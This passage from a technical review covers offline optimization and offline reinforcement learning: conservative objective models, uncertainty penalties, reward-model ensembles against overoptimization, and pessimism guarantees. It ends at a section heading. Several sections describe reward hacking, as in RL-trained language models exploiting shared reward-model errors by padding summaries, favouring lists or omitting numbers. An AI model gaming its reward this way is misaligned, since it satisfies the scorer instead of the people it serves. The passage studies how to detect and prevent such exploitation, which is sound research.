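This pattern suggests that conservatism helps when a search can easily reach designs that don't work at all, such as a robot body that can't walk, and hurts when the ordinary scorer remains reliable everywhere the search can go. In TF Bind 8, a design is a sequence of eight letters, and the training data contain half of all possible sequences, so no design is very unfamiliar. The superconductor result is harder to interpret because its "true" values come from a fitted model, which may itself be wrong about unfamiliar materials.

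The Ant result also depends on the data. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) used a different version of the benchmark, in which plain ascent beat COMs on Ant, 399.9 to 378.8. Both scores were far above the best training example's 108.5.

A more dependable advantage may be that COMs are less sensitive to when the search stops. This matters because someone working offline can't check the true values to decide when to stop. Trabucco and colleagues found that plain ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse if it continued, while COMs kept their performance for longer. COMs also needed fewer attempts. On the hopping task, they came close to their best result with 55 evaluated designs, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its best result, which was lower. However, *Conservative Objective Models For Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a poster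 on the method by Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, lists overfitting on small datasets as an unsolved problem.

### Adversarial training and energy-based models

COM training resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, in which developers search for small changes to a picture that fool the classifier, then train it on the changed pictures with the correct labels. An offline search has no correct values for the designs it finds, so COM training lowers their scores whether or not they were too high. If the ascent finds a design that really is better, its score goes down too.

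*Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* (Beckham and Pal, 2023) shows that the penalty also turns the scorer into a density model. An energy-based model represents a density as exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is a learned function called the energy and Z makes the total probability 1. A common training method, contrastive divergence, raises the density at the data and lowers it at points the model reaches by a short random walk from the data. If the energy is minus the score, this is the COM penalty, except that COMs replace the random walk with gradient ascent, which has no randomness and so finds only the peaks of the density.

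The same network therefore has to predict both a design's value and its log density, and α sets the balance between them. These jobs conflict for a familiar but poor design, which should have a low predicted value and a high density. Beckham and Pal tested this on points along a two-dimensional spiral, where the true value was highest at the centre and only points on the spiral were valid. They found no α that produced samples both on the spiral and close to the centre. When they trained separate networks for density and value and used a weighted sum of their outputs, most samples lay on the innermost part of the spiral. This is a toy problem, but it gives a reason to model familiarity and value separately, as methods that combine a scorer with a separate generative model do.

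### Smoothing the scorer

Yu and colleagues treat exploitation as a problem of jagged scorers, whose output can jump after a tiny change to the input. Their method, RoMA, first trains the scorer on inputs with added noise, while applying the most damaging small change to its weights that the method can find. This favours scorers whose accuracy doesn't depend on exact inputs or weights. During the search, before every move of the candidate, RoMA slightly adjusts the weights to make the scorer as flat as possible at the candidate's current position, while keeping the predicted value there nearly unchanged. The candidate then moves along the gradient of the adjusted scorer.

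Across six tasks and 16 runs, RoMA averaged 1.705, on a scale where 1 is the best training example's score. COMs averaged 1.589 and plain ascent 1.237. RoMA's median designs averaged 1.103, against 0.862 for plain ascent. Yu and colleagues tested RoMA's parts separately on the hopping task and found that the weight changes in training and the adjustments during the search each improved the result.

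But a smooth scorer can still be wrong. The fitted line is already smooth, and RoMA, which lets each layer's weights change by at most 0.5%, would reduce its slope only from 0.750 to 0.746. Training on noisy inputs would flatten the line somewhat more, but it would still rise without limit. Trabucco and colleagues note that smoothing may also not help when the true objective is not smooth. Smoothing is therefore better at correcting small, local errors than a trend that wrongly continues beyond the data.

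### Asking which values the data could support

Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead make the scorer less certain about designs for which the data provide little information. To rate a design x, their method, NEMO, goes through each possible value y, adds the pair (x, y) to the dataset, refits the model, and records the probability p(y | x) that the refitted model assigns to y. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives a distribution over values, and the search maximizes its mean.

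When a design x is near the data, a model can't fit an absurd value for it without contradicting the measurements around it, so only plausible values keep much probability. When x is far from the data, the model can fit almost any value, so the distribution becomes nearly flat and its mean moves towards the middle of the range. A distant design can therefore no longer score highest just because one fitted curve happens to rise there.

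Refitting a neural network for every value at every search step would take far too long, so Fu and Levine's method, NEMO, divides the range of values into 20 or 40 bins and keeps one network per bin, updating each by a few gradient steps as the candidate moves. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, NEMO averaged 1.687, too close to RoMA's 1.705 to tell reliably which is better. NEMO had the best result on superconductors, at 127.0 against 110.0 for COMs and 103.9 for RoMA. Its main drawback is that it trains dozens of networks where a COM needs one.

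Changing the features from which the scorer predicts can also make remote designs look mediocre. Qi, Su, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, train the features to have the same distribution for designs found by the search as for the training data. The more those designs differ from the data, the more information the features must discard to match, including information that separates good designs from bad ones. The predictions for those designs then move towards the average score in the data. As with distances in a learned feature space, a bad design may then be indistinguishable from a good one.

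### Learning to rank instead of to predict values

A search only requires the scorer to rank the better of two designs higher. A scorer that predicts 10, 20 and 30 for designs worth 1, 2 and 3 has large errors but still ranks them correctly. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a scorer by how often it ranks a nearly optimal design no higher than a clearly worse one.

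They also relate this error to ordinary regression. If the true values of two designs differ by at least γ, a scorer can rank them wrongly only if it is off by at least γ/2 on one of them. The probability of a wrong ranking is then at most 4/γ² times the sum of the mean squared errors on the two groups of designs. When γ is small, this limit is too loose to be useful, even for an accurate scorer. Their limit for a scorer trained to rank doesn't contain γ, and they conclude that ranking is better if the scorer ranks the training data well and the training data aren't too different from the best designs.

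This conclusion comes from comparing two upper limits on error, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual error is higher. The comparison is also uneven, since the limit for ranking includes a term for the difference between the training data and the best designs. The limit for regression omits it because its proof treats the data as an equal mixture of nearly optimal and other designs.

Lyu and colleagues' method, DAR, divides the dataset into a high-value and a lower-value group and trains the scorer mostly on pairs with one design from each. On five Design-Bench tasks, DAR had the best average rank of seven methods, 1.6, followed by an earlier ranking method by Tan and colleagues (2025) at 2.6. DAR was best on both DNA tasks and second on the other three, but several of the margins were small, such as 0.988 against 0.982 on TF Bind 8. Lyu and colleagues also trained scorers on the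 worst 60% of designs for a two-variable function with three peaks. DAR's scorer recovered all three peaks, while a regression scorer made the function look flatter than it is and missed one region almost entirely.

Ranking alone does not make a scorer conservative. The fitted line ranks every pair of points in [0, 1] correctly, because a larger x is always better there, but it still leads the search to x = 10. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, the upper limit on the ranking error grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. In their experiment with the two-variable function, the ranking error of all three scorers also rose with distance from the data. They leave conservative versions of ranking to future work.

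### A diffusion model as the scorer

*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines ranking with a measure of familiarity. Its scorer, SPADE, is a diffusion model that generates possible values for a given design. Repeated samples give a mean prediction and a spread. One added loss term keeps the mean close to the measured value and the designs in the right order. Another, the support-proximity term, uses each design's ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. It penalizes a mean that is much higher than the neighbours' average value and requires a larger spread when the neighbours are further away. The search then maximizes the mean minus the spread.

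Across six tasks and eight runs, SPADE had the best mean rank of 24 methods, 2.8, and was first or second on five tasks. On TF Bind 10, which involves ten-letter DNA sequences, it scored 0.915, and the next method scored 0.882. On TF Bind 8 it only matched plain ascent, at 0.923. Plain ascent had a mean rank of 14.0, slightly better than COMs at 15.3 and RoMA at 16.2, so the earlier lead of COMs and RoMA over plain ascent did not carry over to this set of tasks and methods.

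Removing the support-proximity term lowered SPADE's scores by only 0.008 to 0.040, so most of its performance does not depend on the term. The effect may be small because the algorithm computes the term only on designs from the training set. COM training lowers scores at the designs a search finds, whereas SPADE relies on its network to extend the term's effect to designs outside the training set. The term also allows the mean to exceed the neighbours' average by slightly more as the distance grows, although Yang and colleagues intend it to lower the mean for remote designs.

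The diffusion model mattered more on some tasks than on others. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that also predicts a mean and a spread, and kept both additional terms, the score fell from 0.978 to 0.968 on Ant but from 0.915 to 0.802 on TF Bind 10. They tuned the weights of the two terms separately for each task but did not state which score they used to do so. If they tuned on the true objective, SPADE benefited from measurements that an offline user would not have. COMs, by contrast, used one value of τ for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones.

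## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

SPADE's search maximizes a predicted mean minus a spread. This is a lower confidence bound, which in general has the form

LCB(x) = μ(x) − k·σ(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted score of candidate x, σ(x) is the estimated uncertainty as a standard deviation, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The user can change k without retraining the scorer, whereas changing the penalty in a COM means training it again. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning subtract similar penalties from learned models of what an action leads to, and some developers of image generators penalize only the images with the most uncertain scores.

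If errors are Gaussian and σ is right, the true value of a candidate picked in advance lies above its bound with probability 84% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 1.64. A search weakens this guarantee because it favors candidates whose bounds are too high. With 1,000 candidates and independent errors, k must be about 3.9 for all the bounds to hold at once with 95% probability. No choice of k helps much if σ is small where the scorer is badly wrong.

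### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

A Gaussian process treats the values of two candidates as more strongly correlated the closer the candidates are. With one noiseless measurement and the usual bell-shaped correlation, σ is zero at the measured candidate, 80% of its maximum one length scale away, and 99% two length scales away. Far from the measurement, the predicted score also returns to the overall average. But someone has to choose the coordinates and the length scale, so this method has the same difficulties as measuring familiarity by distance.

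A neural network can output a distribution instead of a single score, but the distribution's variance may mostly reflect noise that more data wouldn't remove, such as disagreement among raters about an answer. A conservative search needs an estimate of where data are too sparse, which people usually get from disagreement within an ensemble. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines the two approaches in an ensemble whose members each output a distribution. It measures uncertainty either by the largest gap between two members' scores or by the largest variance that any member predicts.

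Several full-sized scorers take a lot of compute, so many ensembles share one network and differ only in small final layers, called heads. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads led to about the same final quality as three separate reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) needs only one trained reward model. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the roughly 512 weights of the head (a Laplace approximation), and this distribution is wide in the directions that the training data barely constrain. An answer gets a high uncertainty if its score depends on those directions.

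*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating uncertainty on the same preference data: ensembles of heads, ensembles of larger add-on modules, randomly switching off units, and a Laplace approximation. No method was best throughout. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for methods that train only a head and can't change the features beneath it. These did much better when the starting model was already a reward model. The comparison used a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show how reliable the estimates remain during a search.

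### Three rules for combining an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the members' scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation, which is closely related to the paper's third method, to three candidates, each rated by four scorers.

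| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6, 4.5, 4.4, 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.43 |
| B | 9, 8, 2, 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The mean ranks B above A, but the other two rules rank A higher. Even a penalty of 0.15 standard deviations would put A ahead. But if all four scorers are wrong about C, every rule still ranks it first, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

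Taking the minimum also works only if the scorers share a zero point. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which determine only differences in score. One model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do and fit the data equally well. Its score would then always be the minimum, and the other models would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

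### What ensembles fixed

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to measure the true objective. They flipped 25% of its preferences to imitate disagreement among people, then trained much smaller scorers on the result. Each ensemble had five scorers with the same pretrained base and training data, differing only in the random seed, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the examples.

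The first search tested was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers, here up to 12,500, and the search keeps the one with the highest score. Compared with the average single scorer, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as n grew under the mean rule, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

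The second search used reinforcement learning to change the language model. Here the two conservative rules reduced exploitation but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Stopping it with a single scorer required a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the scorers grew about 2.5-fold when the search maximized their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. So maximizing the mean was moving the search towards answers like B.

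Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the scorers more. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. However, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chatbot's replies.

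An ensemble of five differently pretrained scorers also gave better results. With the largest scorers and best-of-n sampling, a separate, larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the original model's on 90% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for five scorers that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for the average single scorer. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. This may be partly because the search chose from at most 64 answers, which gave it far fewer chances to find an extreme error than 12,500 would.

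### Errors that every member shares

Even the more diverse ensembles had candidates like C. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the scorers rated factual accuracy instead, summaries became very short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

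Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate uncertainty far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The straight line fitted to x − x²/4 on [0, 1] is an extreme case. If we fit many such lines, each to its own random sample of 1,000 noiseless points, their predictions at x = 10 have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, but all are about 22.5 too high. A lower confidence bound would need a k of nearly 300 to stop the search from moving right.

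Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured the weakness. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model, and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% of the variance. In a separate test on human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

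Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps most of what that model has learned, including its blind spots. If the model's features barely encode whether a calculation is correct but clearly encode how detailed it looks, every head will have to score by detail. They therefore saw a conflict between using little data, which favors staying close to the pretrained model, and estimating uncertainty, which requires members that differ.

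Separate pretraining is the best-supported way to increase diversity, but it also takes the most compute. Giving each member a different random sample of the data made no significant difference in Gleave and Irving's tests. *RewardUQ* describes a method that takes less compute, which penalizes each head for moving far from its own random starting weights. The heads then keep more of their initial differences where the data don't determine their outputs, but they still use the same features.

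### Deriving the size of the penalty

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty instead of choosing one by trial. They start from the usual objective for training a language model on a reward model, which is the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. They then assume that the scorer gives a probability distribution p over each answer's reward, and work out which single number, the effective reward, should replace r.

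One derivation is Bayesian. It shifts the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and averages this probability over p. The effective reward is then

β ln E[exp(r/β)]

This is never below the mean of p, so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. The other derivation, from distributionally robust optimization, imagines an adversary who replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The worst the adversary can do gives

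−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

which is never above the mean. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the two results are μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β. The same information therefore supports a bonus or a penalty, and the case for the penalty is the concern that the search will exploit errors.

All three ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of the robust formula. As β grows, it approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. For a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With candidate B from the earlier example, it gives:

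| β | Effective reward of B | Gaussian formula for B | Preferred by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | −57.50 | A |
| 1 | 2.07 | −1.25 | A |
| 10 | 4.39 | 4.38 | A |
| 100 | 4.94 | 4.94 | B |

A's effective reward stays between 4.48 and 4.50 throughout. For small β, the Gaussian formula gives B a value below the lowest score any scorer gave it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 members.

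The derivation uses the same β for the distance between policies and for the adversary's cost. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and acknowledge that it isn't necessary. With separate values, the user again has to choose the size of the penalty. The formula also depends on p being right. All four scorers give C a 9, so C's effective reward is 9 for every β.

### What disagreement can and cannot measure

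Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the covariance of the scorers' errors to show how much an ensemble can help. Suppose that J scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Such an ensemble is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. With ρ = 0.5, four scorers are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the more hopeful result that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal in proportion to 1/√n. That rate requires the models' errors to cancel out, which shared errors do not do.

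If the scorers' zero points don't differ systematically, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This variance and the variance of the mean's error sum to σ². For a fixed σ, an ensemble whose members disagree more on average therefore has a more accurate mean, and close agreement can be a sign of shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error shared by all the scorers. If we raise a candidate's assumed true value by some amount and lower every scorer's error by the same amount, the scores stay the same. C could be worth 9 and scored correctly, or it could be worth 3 and overrated by 6 points by every scorer. Only outside evidence, such as a test of the candidate, can distinguish these cases.

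The finite-search guarantee covers a search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with variance v for the error of the mean, the chosen candidate's score overstates its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average, plus any constant offset in the scores. Its true value falls short of the best of the K candidates by at most twice that amount on average. For K = 1,000 and scorers whose errors have standard deviation σ = 1, the limit on overstatement is 3.72 with one scorer and 2.94 with four whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5. Adding more scorers with the same correlation can't reduce the limit below 2.63. With four independent scorers, the limit is 1.86.

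The guarantee suits best-of-K sampling from a fixed model, where one can measure the errors on a separate sample from the same model. If a search uses earlier scores to choose the next candidates, the limit on the errors must hold at every step, given all earlier candidates and scores. A search that follows the score's gradient away from the training data is likely to violate this condition.

In experiments, four scorers from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt, using all four instead of one reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. All these figures were calculated by treating a separate learned scorer as the truth, so its errors can't be distinguished from errors that the ensemble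 shares.

Afrin and Shihab avoided that problem by testing on school mathematics questions, where they could check the answers. Ensembles of five scorers chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers, averaged over the possible ensembles. No alternative to the plain mean, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, was reliably better. The test had only 120 questions, and the language model produced correct answers just 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also computed a version of the guarantee from 80 pairs of answers. It was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

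### Penalizing unfamiliar answers instead

A penalty that measures unfamiliarity instead of disagreement can catch some candidates like C. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers from a language model. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

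They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 512 answers per problem. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. In one example, the reward model alone ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

But the penalty without any reward model reached 80.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing typical answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder and mostly non-mathematical problems, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone and 11.0% for the two combined. These results show that a search can do better by ignoring a bad scorer, but they provide less evidence that the penalty preserves what a good scorer adds.

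The features also matter. When the small network predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, the best final accuracy at any penalty strength was 74.9%. A more accurate predictor wasn't necessarily better, because it could also predict the features of unusual answers and so fail to flag them.

### When the best candidates are the least familiar

Typical answers work well for school mathematics because a capable model's ordinary answers are often right. In a search for a new material, however, the best candidate may be unlike anything in the data. Suppose B is such a material and is worth 8.5, as its two high scores suggest. Using the minimum or the standard-deviation penalty would select A and lose 4 points. If instead the low scores are right and B is worth 1.5, selecting A gains 3 points. If the two cases are equally likely, B is worth 5 on average, so rejecting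 it loses half a point on average. Rejecting B is better on average only if the chance that the high scores are right is below 43%. A strong search lowers that chance because it finds many candidates whose high scores are mistakes.

The form of the penalty also affects how much gain the search gives up. If the estimated uncertainty beyond x = 1 equals the distance from that point, subtracting k standard deviations lowers the slope of the earlier fitted line from 0.75 to 0.75 − k in that region. The search still runs to the end of its range if k is below 0.75, but if k is above 0.75, it stays within the data and gives up the possible gain of 0.25.

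A penalty of λ times the variance grows with the square of the distance, so the search stops at x = 1 + 0.375/λ. With λ = 0.375, it stops at the true optimum, x = 2. With λ = 0.1, it continues to x = 4.75, where the true value is −0.89. With λ = 3, it stops at x = 1.125, where the true value is 0.81. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well in their language-model experiments, but they could check this only because they had a stand-in for the true objective.

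## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

A molecule can be scored on its own, but the value of a robot's movement or a drug dose also depends on the actions that follow. Offline reinforcement learning handles such sequences by using a fixed log of states (situations), actions and rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The scorer is usually a value function, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s.

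### How one overrated action spreads

The log rarely shows the total reward that an action could lead to under a better policy, so the value function learns partly from its own predictions. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, the standard training target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, recorded or not, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards.

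Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 by following a corridor to its end. At one point in the corridor, the value function predicts 10 for a left turn that is not in the dataset and is really worth 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the recorded step just before that point is 9.9, and fifty steps earlier it is still about 6. The network can fit all these targets perfectly and still be wrong about the whole corridor. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner with access to the environment would correct such an error by trying the action, which an offline learner can't do.

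The optimizer's curse also builds up with each step. If each state has ten equally good actions, the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting, each step back adds 1.54 to the overestimate in the targets, which reaches about 31 after twenty steps.

Repeated fitting can diverge even when there are no unseen actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this can happen with unlimited data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear model that contains the true value function. It happens in an example with two states and no rewards, where the first state leads to the second and the second leads back to itself. The model gives them the values w and 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. If the data contain both states equally often, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies w by 6γ/5. With γ = 0.99, a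 starting value of 1 grows to 5.6 after ten rounds. If the data contained only the second state, where a real run spends nearly all its time, each round would multiply w by 0.99 and the error would slowly shrink toward zero.

### Staying with recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to keep the policy away from unrecorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model on the actions in the log and lets the policy choose only among slightly adjusted versions of the actions this model proposes. How well this works depends on the generative model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, note that the usual choice, a variational autoencoder, tends to average distinct behaviours. For example, if some drivers in the log pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average of their actions would steer the car into the obstacle.

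Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions by replacing the maximum in the training target with an expectile of the values of recorded actions. Like an average, an expectile minimizes squared error, but it weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ. Suppose nine in ten of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and one in ten is worth 10. The average (τ = 0.5) is 1, while the expectile is 5 for τ = 0.9 and 9.2 for τ = 0.99. With a high τ, the expectile therefore approximates the value of the best recorded action. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. It can combine good stretches from different recordings, but it has little chance of finding an action better than any in the dataset.

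### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to consider any action and changes the value function. It minimizes

α × (mean Q of the policy's actions − mean Q of recorded actions) + ½ × (mean squared difference between Q and its training target)

Trabucco and colleagues adapted this loss to one-shot design. It takes means only over recorded states, because the training targets never require values at other states. The finished policy can still reach unrecorded states when deployed.

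In a table with one entry per state and action, the first part of the loss shifts each value from its target by −α(π/π_β − 1), where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and π_β is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose action A makes up 90% of the data and action B 10%, the policy chooses each half the time, and α is 0.1. The value of A rises by 0.04 and the value of B falls by 0.40, so the policy's average value falls by 0.18. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, A would fall by 0.06, B by 0.50 and the average by 0.28.

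Kumar and colleagues prove a different lower bound for each version. Without the raising term, and with α large enough to outweigh sampling error, no action in a recorded state has a predicted value above its true value. With the raising term, the guarantee covers only the policy's average value in each recorded state, so the predicted value of a common action such as A may be too high. They prefer the second version because its bound is tighter and evaluating the policy requires only the average. In both versions, the proof requires a smaller α as the dataset grows.

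The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. For an action that nobody took, π_β is zero and the formula has no finite answer. The method is supposed to handle such actions, but in practice their values depend on how the network generalizes.

A common version of CQL replaces the first mean with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum. The penalty then falls mainly on the highest-valued actions, which the policy is most likely to choose. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, and that adding it to existing programs took fewer than 20 lines of code.

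### Penalizing a learned model of the environment

Another approach trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy in simulations run with those models. This provides more experience than the dataset contains, but the policy can exploit the models' errors. MOPO subtracts λ times the estimated uncertainty from every simulated reward. MOReL instead ends a simulated run with a large penalty as soon as the models disagree by more than a set threshold.

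Suppose a recorded route earns a total reward of 8, and an unrecorded shortcut earns 20 in simulation with an uncertainty of 1 at each of its ten steps. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, MOPO scores the shortcut at 10 and chooses it. With λ = 2, the score falls to 0 and MOPO chooses the recorded route. MOReL with an uncertainty threshold of 0.5 rejects the shortcut regardless of the reward predicted at its end. MOPO can therefore accept a moderate risk for a large enough gain, but a large enough overestimate of the reward can also outweigh its penalty.

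### What pessimism guarantees

Choosing between two arms of a slot machine is the simplest case of learning from a log. Suppose the log contains 1,000 pulls of arm 1, with an average reward of 0.60, and 3 pulls of arm 2, with an average of 0.90. Picking the highest average selects arm 2. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of pulls, gives arm 1 a score of 0.57 and arm 2 a score of 0.32, so the choice changes to arm 1. If the true average rewards are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2, the penalized choice earns 0.2 less per pull on average.

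The penalty helps when many arms are poorly sampled. If we add 100 arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, each with 3 recorded pulls, about 12 of them will have given 1 every time. One of these will almost certainly have the highest average, although its expected reward is only 0.5. The added arms' penalized scores can't exceed 0.42, so arm 1 is still chosen, and would be even if we added a million such arms.

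If every arm's true value lies within one penalty of its average, the chosen arm's true value is at least its penalized score, which is at least the best arm's penalized score. The best arm's penalized score is at most two penalties below its true value, so the loss is at most twice the best arm's penalty. If arm 1 is best, this limit is 0.06, however badly the log covers the others. If arm 2 is best, the limit is 1.15, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The assumption also has to hold for all arms at once. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality ensures this with 95% probability only if the penalty is about 1.48/√n, which lowers the scores to 0.55 and 0.05.

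Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this result to sequences. Their method works backwards from the last step and subtracts an uncertainty penalty Γ from the estimated value at each step. If Γ is a valid limit on the estimation error everywhere at once, the policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most

2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

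This limit does not depend on uncertainty about states and actions that the best policy never visits. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall of a method without the penalty mainly to the optimizer's curse, which they call spurious correlation, and to uncertainty about the best policy itself. The penalty removes the first source but not the second.

### How much of the best policy the data must cover

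Theorists measure coverage by dividing how often a policy visits each state and action by how often the data contain them. The coverage ratio C is the largest of these ratios. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 20. In the results that Jiang and Xie survey, the error limit is proportional to √(C/n), where n is now the size of the dataset, so a policy with C = 20 needs 20 times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same error limit.

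All-policy coverage means that C is small for every policy the search might choose. Methods that simply maximize the estimated value need this because they could overrate any poorly covered policy. Single-policy coverage means that C is small for one good policy, which is enough for a suitable pessimistic method. The two conditions can require very different values of C. A task with ten successive two-way choices has 1,024 paths, and at least one of them must make up at most 1/1,024 of the data at the last step, so all-policy coverage requires a C of at least 1,024. If a tenth of the recordings follow the best path, single-policy coverage holds with C = 10.

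C is usually impossible to calculate because it depends on how often a new policy would visit each state in the real environment. Jiang and Xie describe a method that avoids calculating it. The method keeps every value function that is nearly consistent with the data, rates each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. The chosen policy is guaranteed to perform at least nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, which can be useful even if the data don't cover the best policy.

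For environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their limit on the shortfall by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. This rules out a method that reliably finds the best policy whether or not the data cover it. For example, three pulls can't reliably show whether arm 2 is worth 0.8 or 0.5, so any rule risks a wrong choice in one case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) adds that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the data completely miss something the target policy does.

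These results concern the worst case and don't show whether pessimism does best on average. Someone whose prior belief is equivalent to two extra pulls averaging 0.5 would estimate arm 2 at 0.74 and choose it. If that belief fairly describes slot machines in general, arm 2 is the better choice.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

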